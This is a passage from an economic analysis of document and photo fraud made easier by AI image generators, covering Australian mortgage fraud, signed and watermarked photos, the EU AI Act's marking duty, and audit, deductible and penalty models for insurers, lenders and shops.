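| 30% | −$1,380 | 23% |
| 60% | −$3,360 | 11% |
| 100% | −$6,000 | 6% |

A borrower who exaggerates a little and defaults 5% of the time is still profitable, so the lender would lose money by turning that person away. Borrowers who take the money and never make a payment cost the lender closer to the full $10,000, and the profit disappears even if they make up less than 4% of all borrowers. A lender therefore needs to know which kind of liar it attracts at least as much as how many.

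A lender that stops a false application saves only the expected loss on the loan, whereas an insurer that stops a false claim saves the whole payout. If calling an employer costs $30 and the expected loss on a false application is $1,380, calling about every applicant pays for itself once 2.2% of applications are false. For an insurer facing a $10,000 payout, a $30 check would pay for itself once 0.3% of claims are false. Lenders are therefore even less likely to audit small lies on applications than the size of the lies suggests.

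The risk from false mortgage applicants depends on house prices. For example, a lender might earn $20,000 on a $400,000 loan that is repaid and lose $80,000 if the borrower defaults and it sells the house. If 10% of false applicants default, the lender still earns an average of $10,000 on each, so even a loan book full of them would make money. If house prices then fall, a default might cost $160,000, and the default rate might be 25% for false applicants and 5% for honest ones. The lender would then lose an average of $25,000 on each false applicant and earn $11,000 on each honest one, so its profit would disappear once false applicants made up about 31% of borrowers. But it would already have made the loans. A lender that judges its checks by recent defaults will relax them during a boom, which is roughly what the American bank did.

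### Suspected fraud in Australia

Australian authorities and banks have published a lot about false loan documents in 2026. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders* describes Operation Claw, in which the country's financial-intelligence agency combined data from ten banks. The agency identified "potentially hundreds of millions of dollars" in suspected fraudulent loans, mostly on properties in Sydney. The applications contained inflated incomes, misrepresented jobs, and invented or unverifiable businesses. The same brokers, accountants and law firms appeared repeatedly. Each bank had seen only part of the pattern, as had each of the four fruit shops that received the same altered photo.

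Tchetchenian (2026) reports in *AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe* that AUSTRAC referred brokers it suspected of involvement to other authorities and regulators. These referrals reflect suspicion and are not findings of guilt.

Press estimates of the total are higher. *Australia Signals Need to Act on Loan Fraud Seen at A$1 Billion* (Haigh, 2026) reported that Commonwealth Bank alone might have A$1 billion in loans obtained with doctored documents. MPA's *AUSTRAC refers hundreds over alleged mortgage fraud* cites at least A$4 billion across the five largest banks by August. The banks and AUSTRAC may be counting different loans or using different standards of suspicion. Even A$4 billion is 0.16% of the A$2.5 trillion mortgage market, far below any break-even share in the examples above.

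The banks found these loans without a wave of defaults. Mortgage arrears remained low in March 2026, according to Australian Broker's *RBA flags higher global risks as credit growth heats up at home*. AUSTRAC found cases in which offshore or third-party money covered the repayments. Such a borrower has a false income on file and a perfect payment record, so a lender that waits for defaults will not detect the false income. The harm may fall on someone other than the bank, because a false income can disguise where the money came from. AUSTRAC did not find widespread money laundering but warned that criminals could exploit the same weaknesses.

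Brokers have taken much of the blame. Tchetchenian's November article, *Matos claims 'majority' of mortgage fraud stems from broker channel*, reports that ANZ's chief executive, Nuno Matos, told a parliamentary hearing that most of the mortgage fraud in the bank's review had come through brokers. But brokers arrange 81.6% of new Australian home loans, according to *Broker bodies spell out what to do when loan documents look altered* (Martin, 2026). If ANZ's share is similar, most of its fraud would come through brokers even if their customers were no more dishonest than others. ANZ would have to compare fraud rates per loan to show that brokers are a special risk. *CBA CEO pushes back on broker blame in mortgage fraud debate* (Ell, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank's chief executive also blames technology and other groups of customers.

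### How much of this involves AI

AUSTRAC's announcement does not mention AI, and much of what it describes depended more on people than on software. Even if a generator makes the payslip, someone still has to register a shell company and answer its phone when a bank calls to confirm a salary. *NAB investigation reveals involvement of accountants in major loan fraud* (Brownlee, 2026) covers a suspected syndicate that allegedly included accountants, whom a lender might call to check a document. The lender's own employees can also be involved, and the lawyers Rigby and Shackell (2026) list malicious insiders among the banks' risks in *Mortgage fraud*.

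People in the United States also forged documents without current AI tools. Lee (2026), in *Mortgage fraud case shows AI's fake-document risk*, reports on crimes from earlier in the decade and argues that the forged documents would be much easier to make today.

AI probably adds fraud by individual applicants who have no syndicate behind them. Australian Broker's *Banks are solid, but APRA is watching* reports that ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, has warned about AI-generated payslips and bank statements. According to MPA's *Lenders stop $1.5bn in suspected fraud attempts*, the credit bureau Equifax counted more than A$1.5 billion in fraudulent applications that Australian lenders stopped in 2025. This total covers financial applications in general, not just mortgages. Equifax saw more people altering details on their own applications, and linked this to pressure on household budgets.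 Home loan cases were fewer but involved larger sums. Like the British insurers' totals, these figures leave out fraud that the lenders missed.

In a survey of 1,018 borrowers by the research platform OurTop10, 18% said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan. The headline of Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) goes further than the survey, which did not separate truthful documents from false ones. Someone who asked a chatbot to tidy up a letter about their job could have answered yes. Only 6% said they had used AI to produce payslips or other proof of income. The share who had used AI to create or alter documents was 56% among borrowers under 30 and 36% among those aged 30 to 45. These figures fit the overall 18% only if at least half of the respondents were over 45.

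Angel Zhong, a finance professor quoted in the article, thinks some young buyers facing high prices come to see an altered payslip "as a shortcut rather than as fraud". In Dionne and colleagues' terms, their moral cost has fallen. Many presumably intend to repay, and they may be profitable customers for the lender as long as house prices don't fall.

Fortiro, which sells document checks, gives the highest rate of suspected document fraud. Its chief executive says 7% of the documents it sees show signs of fraud (Martin, 2026, *AUSTRAC uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud, FBAA calls for industry unity*). That is more than 40 times the 0.16% of mortgage lending under suspicion, but signs of fraud aren't proof, lenders may send Fortiro their most doubtful files, and some of the applications those documents supported never became loans.

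### People who can prove their income only on paper

An employee's salary leaves records with the employer, the tax office and the bank, so a lender can check an odd-looking payslip with one of them. A cleaner whom six households pay in cash may have only a notebook and some receipts, all written by the cleaner. A builder with a small firm has invoices, but the builder issued those too, and a tax return covers last year's work. Irregular earners also need more documents to prove their income, because three months of uneven takings show much less than the three payslips that can establish a steady salary.

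In the American data, self-employed borrowers were far more likely than others to choose low-documentation loans. Jiang and colleagues point out that many had no standard wage forms and that some, for tax reasons, did not want to reveal their cash flow. The researchers left the self-employed out of their estimate of exaggerated income because these borrowers had honest reasons to avoid the paperwork.

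The self-employed were not especially bad risks either. The study's coefficients imply that, with other characteristics equal, self-employment raised the chance of delinquency by about two percentage points at most. Low-documentation loans were useful to people who couldn't prove their income, but *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market* attributes most of the loans' extra risk to borrowers who could have verified their income and chose not to. Those borrowers were also more likely to exaggerate it.

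Forgers could again concentrate among applicants with irregular incomes. In a hypothetical pool of loan applicants, 900 are honest employees, 100 are honest self-employed people and 20 are forgers. If the forgers divide themselves in the same proportions as the honest applicants, two of them claim to be self-employed, and about 2% of self-employed applications are false. The lender then starts confirming every salary with the employer, or with the tax office, as Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe* (2026) says Australian banks want to do. In response, all 20 forgers claim to run businesses whose income has not yet appeared on a tax return. The false share of self-employed applications rises to 17%, even though the honest applicants are the same. That is not far below the 23% at which the lender's profit disappeared in the personal loan example.

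## Getting evidence from the source instead of the claimant

Asking the tax office works against the forgers in that example because they can't alter its records. Insurers and shops can also look for evidence that the claimant can't easily alter, but each alternative costs money and proves less than they would like.

| Evidence | What it proves | Who bears the cost | Who cannot supply it | How it fails |
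|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo taken live in the payer's app | The app received the picture at a known time | Payer for the software, customer for the time | People who have already cleaned up or repaired the damage | Staged scenes, compromised phones |
| Signed photo | A certain type of device recorded the picture | Buyers of newer phones | Owners of other phones | Staged scenes, photos of screens |
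| Model maker's watermark | A participating model made or edited the file | Model maker | Does not apply, since honest photos need no mark | Unmarked models, lost marks |
| Payroll, tax or bank data | An employer, tax office or bank holds the record | Lender for the fee, applicant in privacy | People paid in cash, new businesses | Sham employers |
| Structured electronic invoice | A registered business issued the invoice | Businesses and tax authorities | People who bought from private sellers | Dishonest businesses |
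| Return or inspection | The condition of the goods when somebody examines them | Usually the payer | People who have thrown the goods away | Swapped goods |

### Photos taken inside the payer's app

A claims app can require the driver to take photos within the app, block uploads from the phone's gallery and send each new photo straight to the insurer. It can also prompt for particular views, such as the number plate and then the dent, without revealing the order in advance.

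The insurer then knows from its own clock when the pictures arrived. With an ordinary upload, it has to rely on the file. Zhang and colleagues report that Chinese merchants and platform workers check a photo's metadata, but a claimant who can alter the photo may be able to alter the metadata too.

Live capture raises the forging cost, and the audit model gives a value for that. If the insurer audits just often enough to deter lying, adding Δf to the forging cost saves it

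c × Δf / (t + B)

in audits on every claim. Suppose an audit costs €280, the penalty is €500 and live capture adds €20 to the cost of a fake. The insurer saves €8 on each €200 claim but only about €1 on each €5,000 claim, because €20 hardly matters to someone who stands to gain €5,000. Ten minutes of an honest customer's time, at €20 an hour, is worth €3.33. The requirement is therefore worthwhile for the small claim but wasteful for the large one, although the insurer saves money on both because it doesn't pay for the customer's time.

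Some honest customers have nothing left to film, such as a family that has already dried the floor and thrown out the rug. Customers can also stage damage. If somebody has tampered with the phone's software, the app may receive a picture that the camera never took. Signed photos are meant to address this last weakness.

### From the camera to the verifier

Most signed photos follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The standard attaches a *provenance* record to a file, showing where it came from and what happened to it. On a phone with a protected chip, it works roughly like this:

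1. The manufacturer keeps a secret signing key in the chip. A certificate links that key to an approved product.
2. The driver takes a photo, and the camera software turns the sensor's readings into a picture.
3. The software calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time, the device and any AI processing.
4. The chip signs the record, and the phone attaches it to the photo.
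5. If the driver crops the photo in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a signed record of the crop.
6. The insurer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and confirms that the certificates come from issuers it trusts.

If somebody enlarges the dent with a tool that ignores the standard, the old record no longer matches the picture.

Google (2025) announced that its Pixel 10 phones would support the standard, using their main processor and a separate security chip. According to 9to5Google, every photo from the phone's own camera app carries a record, and Google is extending support to video on the Pixel 8 and later models.

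In September, Apple (2026) described a different system it has built, called Reference Image. Apple objects that C2PA-based systems sign a photo only after the phone has processed it, so a compromised operating system could change the picture first. On the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, the main camera's sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, so the phone's software can't alter them unnoticed. Because raw pixels aren't a viewable picture, Apple's servers process them and Apple signs the result.

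Apple also provides an earliest and a latest time for each photo. The phone collects a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and another after taking the picture. If a driver buys cover at 3 p.m. and later submits a claim with a photo of a dent taken between 2:40 and 2:50 that afternoon, the dent must be older than the policy.

Insurers could also require a signed photo before selling comprehensive cover. This would make it harder for a customer to pass off a damaged car as undamaged, the trick that worried van der Laan. A second signed photo after an accident would show that the damage happened between the two, provided both show the same car.

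### What a signature leaves open

A signature shows that a device recorded a scene, but the scene itself can be staged. When Apple published its design, developers pointed out that someone could photograph a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). A driver could also damage a car with a hammer and take a genuine photo of the damage.

Even so, a signature could make lying more expensive. If signed photos meant that Bob, the cyclist in Lauzier's example, could inflate his claim only by using the sledgehammer, an ordinary policy with a deductible would again give him no reason to do so. But if the insurer would accept a signed photo of a screen showing a fake image, he could still fake the damage cheaply. The signature's value therefore depends on whether the insurer can recognise such photos.

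The idea of a camera that can authenticate its pictures comes from human-rights work. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human-rights group WITNESS and the Guardian Project began building such tools about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. A human-rights witness wants others to accept a true picture, whereas an insurance claimant gets paid if the insurer accepts the picture, whether or not it is true.

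Apple's privacy protections also limit what an insurer can learn. An outsider can't tell whether the same phone took two Reference Images. This protects photographers in dangerous places, but it means an insurer can't use the signatures to discover that one phone took the photos for 20 claims under different names.

A missing signature doesn't prove that a photo is fake, because the customer may have an older phone or may not have switched on Apple's optional mode. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a C2PA record can also disappear when someone uploads, resizes or screenshots a photo.

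Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are false and none of the 20 has a signed photo. If 10% of honest customers send signed photos, 2.2% of the claims without signed photos are false, barely above the 2% for all claims. If 90% of honest customers send them, the share rises to 17%. An insurer would then have good reason to look harder at claims without signed photos, but 83% of those claims would still be honest.

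### Watermarks from model makers

Model makers can also mark what their systems produce. Google's SynthID alters an image's pixels in a pattern that a detector can find but people can't see. Since May 2026, OpenAI has used SynthID for images alongside C2PA records, because the pattern is more likely to survive a screenshot and the record contains more detail.

Google's figures suggest that marked images are now common. Google had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content by November 2025, according to *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, and more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). These totals cover output of every kind and don't measure how many marked images reach insurers or shops.

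OpenAI opened its checker to other companies' software in July, so an insurer could run it on every claim. The public version accepts PDFs as well as images and audio, but OpenAI says the checker finds marks only on files its own tools processed. If it finds none, OpenAI draws no conclusion about where the file came from.

A mark shows that a model handled a file, not that the claim is fraudulent. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 photos are fake, that 30% of the fakes carry a detectable mark, and that 1% of the honest photos do too because customers used AI to tidy them up. The checker flags six fakes and about ten honest photos. Of the 984 photos without a mark, 14 are fake. That is 1.4%, compared with 2% of all the photos, so an adjuster should trust an unmarked photo only slightly more than before the check.

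Adjusters may trust unmarked photos too much. Google cites research on an "implied truth effect", in which people wrongly assume that content without an AI label did not come from AI. On the Pixel 10, Google separates media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without such proof. An insurer that did the same would treat an unmarked photo as unproven.

In the red-flag model, a watermark is a flag that some liars can avoid, for example by using a model that doesn't add one. One merchant in the Chinese refund study said that the shop's detection tools mainly look for watermarks and find nothing once those are gone. Watermarks should work best against people who make a single fake with a popular chatbot and don't think about detection. Many of those who lied for the first time because forgery had become easy may fit this description.

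### The European duty to mark AI output

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark their AI systems' output since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) confirms that this grace period has ended. Providers that do not comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

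A voluntary code sets out how providers can comply with the Act. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the code generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique meets all the Act's requirements. Providers that sign the code must offer detectors, generally for free, and must make their watermark detection work together by 2 February 2027. An insurer might then not have to check each photo with every model maker separately.

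By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs (European Commission, 2026). The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the market the code covers, because small firms and companies that sell detection tools can also sign.

The duty has several limits that matter to payers:

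- It applies to the companies that provide AI systems. A claimant who wants to deceive an insurer can look for a system whose provider ignores the law.
- It does not require marks on images generated before 2 August 2026.
- It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. This should keep some honest customers' lightly corrected photos free of marks, but a fake that combines ordinary edits could escape too.
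- Britain has no equivalent duty, although British insurers can still check for marks that international providers add.

The marking requirement also applies to open-source systems, but a mark is hard to guarantee once people can run and change a model on their own computers. Faegre Drinker also notes that robust marking remains difficult for text. This is a particular problem for lenders because the forged bank statements in the study by Ren and colleagues were genuine PDFs with a few details changed.

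Enforcement of the EU's rules on marking AI content has barely begun. Poland's enforcement office, the first national one in the EU, opened on 28 October, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Common technical standards for marking were still unfinished when the December deadline arrived.

### Income data from employers, tax offices and banks

A lender can avoid forged PDFs by getting the data from whoever holds it. The applicant gives permission, often by logging in to a bank or payroll account, and the data goes directly to the lender. In the United States, lenders can also request tax transcripts from the IRS with the borrower's consent, and Equifax sells income records it collects from employers.

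Such a check can be cheap enough to use on everyone, not just on people who seem suspicious. In the earlier loan example, a $30 call to the employer paid for itself once 2.2% of applications were false. A reliable $5 check would pay for itself at 0.36%.

Getting evidence from the source also has drawbacks for applicants. Three months of bank transactions may reveal a medical problem or a gambling habit as well as the salary that three payslips would show. People who are paid in cash, or whose new business has not yet filed a tax return, can't provide the record.

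A direct feed proves that the record exists, but the job behind it may be fake. Suppose a fraud ring sets up a sham employer that actually pays an applicant $6,000 a month for three months. If the ring gets back everything except 25% in taxes, the false record costs $4,500 to create, compared with about a dollar for a fake payslip. Someone who never intends to repay a $10,000 loan still profits, but someone who only wants to exaggerate their income a little probably won't do this. For a $400,000 mortgage, $4,500 is a minor expense. Direct data therefore protects small loans best, just as the cost of forgery used to protect small claims.

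Some people will move real money to support a false application, as in the Australian cases where offshore or third-party money covered the repayments. A bank feed would have recorded those payments accurately, but not the reason for them.

### Structured electronic invoices

A *structured electronic invoice* is a data file with fixed fields for the seller, buyer, tax and amount, whereas an ordinary invoice is a page for people to read. The seller's software sends the file through an approved network or a government system. Italy has required such invoices for most domestic sales since 2019, and Belgium has required them for most sales between its businesses since January 2026.

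If an insurer can look up the garage's original invoice, it can detect when a driver has changed €400 to €1,600 on a copy. The garage itself can still issue a false invoice, but it then has to declare the false sale. With value added tax at 20%, inflating an invoice by €1,200 adds €200 to the garage's tax bill, or about 17 cents per false euro.

In the simplest model without audits, the insurer can raise its payment for each extra euro of claimed damage by no more than it costs to fake that euro. A structured invoice might raise this limit from one cent to 17 cents, but full cover pays a whole euro for each euro of damage. The insurer would therefore still need audits to catch a dishonest garage, and it would need to know if the garage later cancelled the invoice.

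Many countries' rules cover only sales between businesses. A householder claiming for a ruined rug may have only a till receipt, and someone who bought the rug from a neighbour may have no receipt at all. Extending the rules to every shop would impose costs on millions of sales to help verify a small number of claims.

### Returns, inspections and coded labels

For physical goods, the most direct evidence is the item itself. Merchants in the Chinese refund study offer a return or an exchange partly as a test. One said that dishonest buyers turn down both because "they want money". Turning down these offers, like refusing to send a video, is only weak evidence of dishonesty.

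Returns also create opportunities for fraud. The study describes buyers who send back counterfeit goods, and others who get a refund once the parcel is on its way and then ask the courier to bring it back to them. A platform can prevent this by refunding buyers only after the shop has opened the parcel, but honest buyers then have to wait for their money and trust the shop to report fairly on what it found.

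Checking a coded label costs the shop and the buyer less than a return. The manufacturer gives each item its own code, and the shop scans it if there is a dispute. One of the platform workers described using anti-counterfeiting codes this way, and Zhang and colleagues recommend building such markers into products. A code can show that a returned handbag is the one the shop sold, but not that a crack in a photo is real, because someone could edit the crack into a genuine picture of the item and its label.

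The cost of labels per complaint depends on how often customers complain, because the shop has to label every item it sells. Suppose a label costs 5 cents, an item sells for $20 and 2% of buyers complain. The labels then cost $2.50 per complaint. If 10% of complaints are false, false refunds cost an average of $2 per complaint, so the shop loses money on labels even if they stop every false refund. If 5% of buyers complain, the labels cost $1 per complaint, and the shop breaks even if they stop half of the false refunds. Having the customer return the item would cost far more in either case, at $30 for shipping and handling.

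### Automated cross-checks

Software can also compare a claim with several independent records before anyone orders an audit. For a hail claim, it can look up whether hail fell near the car that day. It can check a garage's system to see whether the car came in and which parts the mechanic ordered, and it can search earlier claims for the same number plate or photo.

These checks differ in how easily a liar can prepare for them. A weather record can expose someone who reports hail on a dry day, but many people know when it last hailed. The record also can't show which of the 500 cars in a neighbourhood the hail damaged. A garage's parts order is better evidence because it concerns one car. A search for earlier copies can reveal that a photo was copied from the internet, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a newly generated picture has no earlier copy.

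The software first has to turn the customer's description into data it can compare. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* tested this on simulated workplace-injury claims. In a sample of 100, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly identified the injured body part in 91% of cases and the cause of the injury in 83%. Current models are probably better. But at an error rate of 17%, an insurer that treated every misread cause as a contradiction would suspect about 167 of 980 honest claimants. The insurer should therefore confirm the facts with the customer before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

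The saving per audit depends on how many audits a cross-check makes unnecessary. If the check costs m and settles a share q of the cases, running it before a full audit pays when

m < q × c.

Suppose a €2 check of garage records reliably settles 30 of the 67 flagged claims, which would each cost €280 to audit. The insurer spends €134 on checks and saves €8,400 on audits, a net saving of about €123 per flagged claim. If it checked all 1,000 claims and avoided the same 30 audits, the saving would fall to about €96 per flagged claim, although it might also find fraud among the unflagged claims. The €2 price and the 30 settled cases are assumptions, and an insurer can replace them with its own figures by auditing a sample of the claims the software settled.

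Adding a second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two checks that each miss 20% of false claims will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same claims. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence for this reason. If a model finds that a photo is consistent with an invoice, that is weak evidence for the claim, because the same person may have faked both. A record from the garage reduces this problem because the claimant did not write it.

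### Who gains from trusted evidence

Catalini and colleagues argue that provenance becomes more valuable as content becomes cheaper to produce. In their model, people verify something only when doing so costs less than their budget for it. A trustworthy record of origin lowers that cost, so people verify more. Buyers who can't otherwise tell good work from bad will pay extra for work with such a record.

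The same reasoning gives a value for a signed photo, which rises as unsigned photos become less trustworthy. Suppose an insurer pays €1,284 per claim without an audit, and 0.5% of claims with signed photos are false. If 1% of claims with unsigned photos are false, a signature reduces the expected loss by €6.42 per claim. At 2%, the reduction is €19.26, and at 8% it is €96.30.

Catalini and colleagues' argument is theoretical and mainly concerns the work of AI agents. Their premium also requires a signal that is hard to fake. If people could easily get a signature by photographing a screen, false claims would spread among signed photos too, and the premium would disappear.

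Whoever controls the trusted evidence may keep much of its value. Catalini and colleagues expect a few large firms to dominate high-assurance verification because few others could afford to guarantee the results. Reference Image already depends on Apple for the sensor, the timestamps and the final signature. InfoQ reports that developers questioned this reliance because the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

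Data brokers could gain similar power. If each false application costs a lender $1,380, the lender would pay up to $27.60 for a reliable income check when 2% of applications are false, and up to $69 when 5% are. A broker with the only reliable records could raise its price as fraud spread, even if its own costs stayed the same. Most of the money lenders saved by catching forgers would then go to the broker.

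Competition would limit that power. European payments law requires banks to give licensed services access to an account when the customer agrees, so no single broker controls the data. C2PA is an open standard that many device makers can adopt. But if a payer accepts evidence from many sources, dishonest claimants will look for the one that is easiest to fool. An insurer that accepts only Apple's signatures avoids this problem but has to turn away every driver with another phone.

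## Changing payment rules, contracts and penalties

A payer can also leave the evidence as it is and reduce the gain from a false claim or increase the penalty for it. It can pay less, pay for repairs instead of giving cash, refuse to deal with certain customers or report them to the police. Each response changes part of the deterrence rule, which requires a payer to audit at least (t − f) / (t + B) of claims.

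| Response | Main effect | Case from 2025 or 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for automatic payment | Smaller t without a check, higher audit rate above the limit | – | Predicted |
| Higher deductible | Smaller t | – | Predicted |
| Repair or replacement instead of cash | Smaller t, lower c | Network repair shops' 46.7% share of American car inspections, 2025 | Existing practice, growth predicted |
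| Cover that pays on a measured event | No claimant's evidence, c close to zero | – | Predicted |
| End of refund-only | Audit rate, because the merchant decides | China, April to July 2025 | Observed, but incomplete |
| Customer scores and bans | Audit rate and B | Hengshan county, around January 2026 | Observed |
| Shared databases and investigators | Lower c, some commitment | Australia, November 2025; Britain, 2026 | Announced |
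| Prosecution | Larger B | Sentences in Britain, China and the United States | Observed |

"Predicted" means that the response follows from the theory. Some firms may already have adopted it.

### Limits on unchecked payments

If a payer settles every claim below a known limit without checking it, dishonest claimants can keep their claims just under that limit. One employee in AppZen's data submitted 45 fake receipts averaging just under $50, for a total of about $2,250. A limit of $20 would have reduced that to $900 for the same number of receipts. A cap of $200 a year on each person's unchecked claims would have reduced it further, without affecting colleagues who rarely claim.

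The payer could also keep the limit secret and vary it at random. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $50, a review always exposes a false claim, and a claimant who is caught loses only the payout. A false claim for x dollars then succeeds with probability 1 − x/50. The most profitable false claim is $25, which earns $12.50 on average, compared with $50 under a fixed limit of $50. A fixed limit of $12.50 would also reduce the gain to $12.50. But if honest claims are spread evenly between $0 and $50, the payer would have to review 75% of them, compared with 50% under the random limit. Either rule makes sense only if reviews are cheap, as they are when software matches receipts with card records.

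Lenders can limit the gain from fraud by making the first loan small. In the earlier example, a fraud ring spent $4,500 on three months of sham wages to support a $10,000 loan that nobody intended to repay. If the lender offered new customers only $3,000, the ring would lose money unless it repaid enough loans to qualify for a larger one. But an honest new customer who needs $10,000 would also have to wait to borrow that much.

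### Deductibles

A higher deductible reduces the payout on every claim. If the European insurer added €500 to its deductible, its average payout would fall from €1,284 to €784. If the penalty for lying were €5,000 and forgery cost nothing, the audit rate needed to deter lying would then fall from 20.4% to 13.6%.

That helps an insurer with commitment, but an insurer that audits only when an audit pays for itself may end up with more fraud, because each false claim it catches now saves less. Its break-even share of false claims, c/t, rises from 21.8% to 35.7%. For every 1,000 genuine claims, it would receive 556 false ones instead of 279, and false claims and audits would cost it about €436,000 in total instead of €358,000. This would happen only if enough customers were willing to lie, and the European insurer seems to have had far fewer than that. The insurer would also pay €500,000 less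 on the genuine claims, but its customers would bear that loss.

Bourgeon and Picard prove a more surprising version of this result, in which the insurer should pay more than the customer lost. This holds in their basic model when the insurer cannot commit in advance to auditing and never cuts payments on genuine claims. The larger payout makes audits more profitable, so the insurer starts auditing at a lower level of fraud. Real insurers have good reasons not to overpay, since customers may crash deliberately if they would profit from it.

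A deductible does little to prevent claim inflation. A driver with €900 of damage and a €500 deductible receives €400. If the driver claims €1,400, the insurer pays €900, so each euro added to the claim earns the driver a full euro. The driver may see the lie as a way of getting the deductible back. A contract that pays 80% of each claim reduces the gain to 80 cents per added euro, but also makes honest drivers bear a fifth of their loss.

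### Repairs, replacements and measured events

A free repair is worth nothing to a driver whose car is undamaged, and a driver with a real dent gains nothing by exaggerating it unless the driver and the garage share the money. The mechanic examines the car before repairing it, so the insurer gets an inspection at little extra cost. Insurers had repair networks before image generators existed, so only a rise in the networks' share of repairs would count as a response to cheap forgery.

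Replacement works less well for goods that people can resell. Someone who falsely reports a £500 phone as stolen gets a second phone, which might sell for £350. With a penalty of £500, the required audit rate falls only from 50% to 41%.

Insurance that pays when a measured event occurs needs no photo, so householders can't change the payout by editing one. A policy might pay €1,000 to every insured home in a district when the local gauge records more than 50 mm of rain in a day. But the gauge doesn't measure the damage in each cellar. Suppose 50 of 1,000 insured homes suffer €1,000 of damage in a year, and the policy pays 60 homes, of which 40 have damage. Ten families with flooded cellars receive nothing, and 20 with dry ones receive €1,000 each. An ordinary policy that paid 50 genuine claims and ten false ones would also pay out €60,000, before the cost of audits, and every family with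 damage would get its money.

Event-based cover therefore suits losses that closely follow something an outsider measures, such as rainfall or a flight delay, but not a scraped car door or a broken vase, which no public instrument records.

### China's retreat from refund-only

Chinese platforms changed who decides on a refund in 2025. On 22 April, Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou asked for public comments on new after-sales rules following widespread abuse, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). Fan (2025) reported in *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules* that Taobao, Pinduoduo and JD.com would scrap their refund-only policies entirely and let merchants handle refund requests made after delivery. Pinduoduo had introduced the policy in 2021 to please customers.

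The government had pushed for the change. *Chinese e-commerce platforms to end refund-without-returns amid weak economy* (Inside Retail Asia, 2025) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said officials had met the platforms and concluded that the practice had to end by July, after which only merchants could initiate such refunds. One of them said the aim was to protect merchants during an economic slowdown. The previous July, hundreds of people had protested at an office of Temu, Pinduoduo's international sister platform, over its refund policy.

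The new rule lets merchants, who usually bear the loss, decide on refunds, so the party deciding now has a reason to review mid-sized ones. Reviewing a 20-yuan refund still isn't worthwhile, and merchants who fear bad reviews may go on paying. Platforms also seem to have kept some power over refunds. When Li Ran, the clothes seller in Xiao's 2026 report, refused a refund, the platform paid the buyer anyway. The man in Hengshan who made fruit look rotten probably obtained some of his refunds after the July deadline, since a platform didn't report him to the police until January 2026. Merchants may have approved those refunds themselves, which the rule still allows.

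### Scores and bans

A score lets a payer audit some customers more often than others, and a ban adds to the penalty for lying. Suppose a customer would lose future convenience worth $150 if a shop closed their account. The shop then has to audit only 21% of $40 refund requests to deter that customer from lying, compared with 100% if there is no penalty. If the customer can open another account for $5 worth of trouble, the shop has to audit 89% of requests. Bans are therefore much more useful when an account is hard to replace, for example because it is tied to a verified identity.

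Several e-commerce platforms listed the whole county of Hengshan as high-risk because of one man's refunds, police told Chinese media, according to 山西卫视's *因为一个人全县被电商平台拉黑？* (2026). Merchants who saw a Hengshan address refused to ship, and residents struggled to buy durians and cherries online, the Chinese newspaper Peninsula Metropolis Daily reported.

Refusing to ship stops false refund claims from that county, but it is a poor deterrent. It penalised the man and all his innocent neighbours alike, and he could still have used an address in the next county.

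### Why one firm audits too little

One Chinese fruit seller spent far more on checking a claim than the claim was worth. In a dispute over $28, a buyer sent him photos of a mouldy durian, but his shipping footage showed a different fruit. City News Service's *Seller Drives 1,600km Over US$28 Dispute, Sparking 'Refund-Only' Abuse Debate* describes how he twice made a 1,600-kilometre round trip to the buyer's city, spent more than 5,000 yuan and searched the bins near the buyer's home for the packaging. The police eventually found that the buyer had fabricated the photos.

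The seller paid about 25 times the value of the refund. If the story scared other buyers out of lying, most of the benefit went to other fruit sellers. Insurers face the same problem on a larger scale, and they are also tempted to skip audits once people have stopped lying. Suppose an insurer with a fifth of the market spends €100,000 on extra audits, which prevent €300,000 of fraud across the market because people come to believe that insurers check. The insurer saves only €60,000 of that, a net loss of €40,000, so it won't order the audits. If all the insurers split the bill by market share, it pays €20,000 to save the same €60,000.

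Picard proposes an agency that pays for audits out of a common fund, which deals with both problems. At the European insurer, a random audit cost €280 and recovered €103 on average. If the fund paid €177 of that cost, an insurer acting only for profit would start auditing when 8% of claims were false instead of 21.8%. The insurer's contribution to the fund must not depend on how many audits it orders, or the insurer would again save money by ordering fewer.

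### Shared bodies in Australia and Britain

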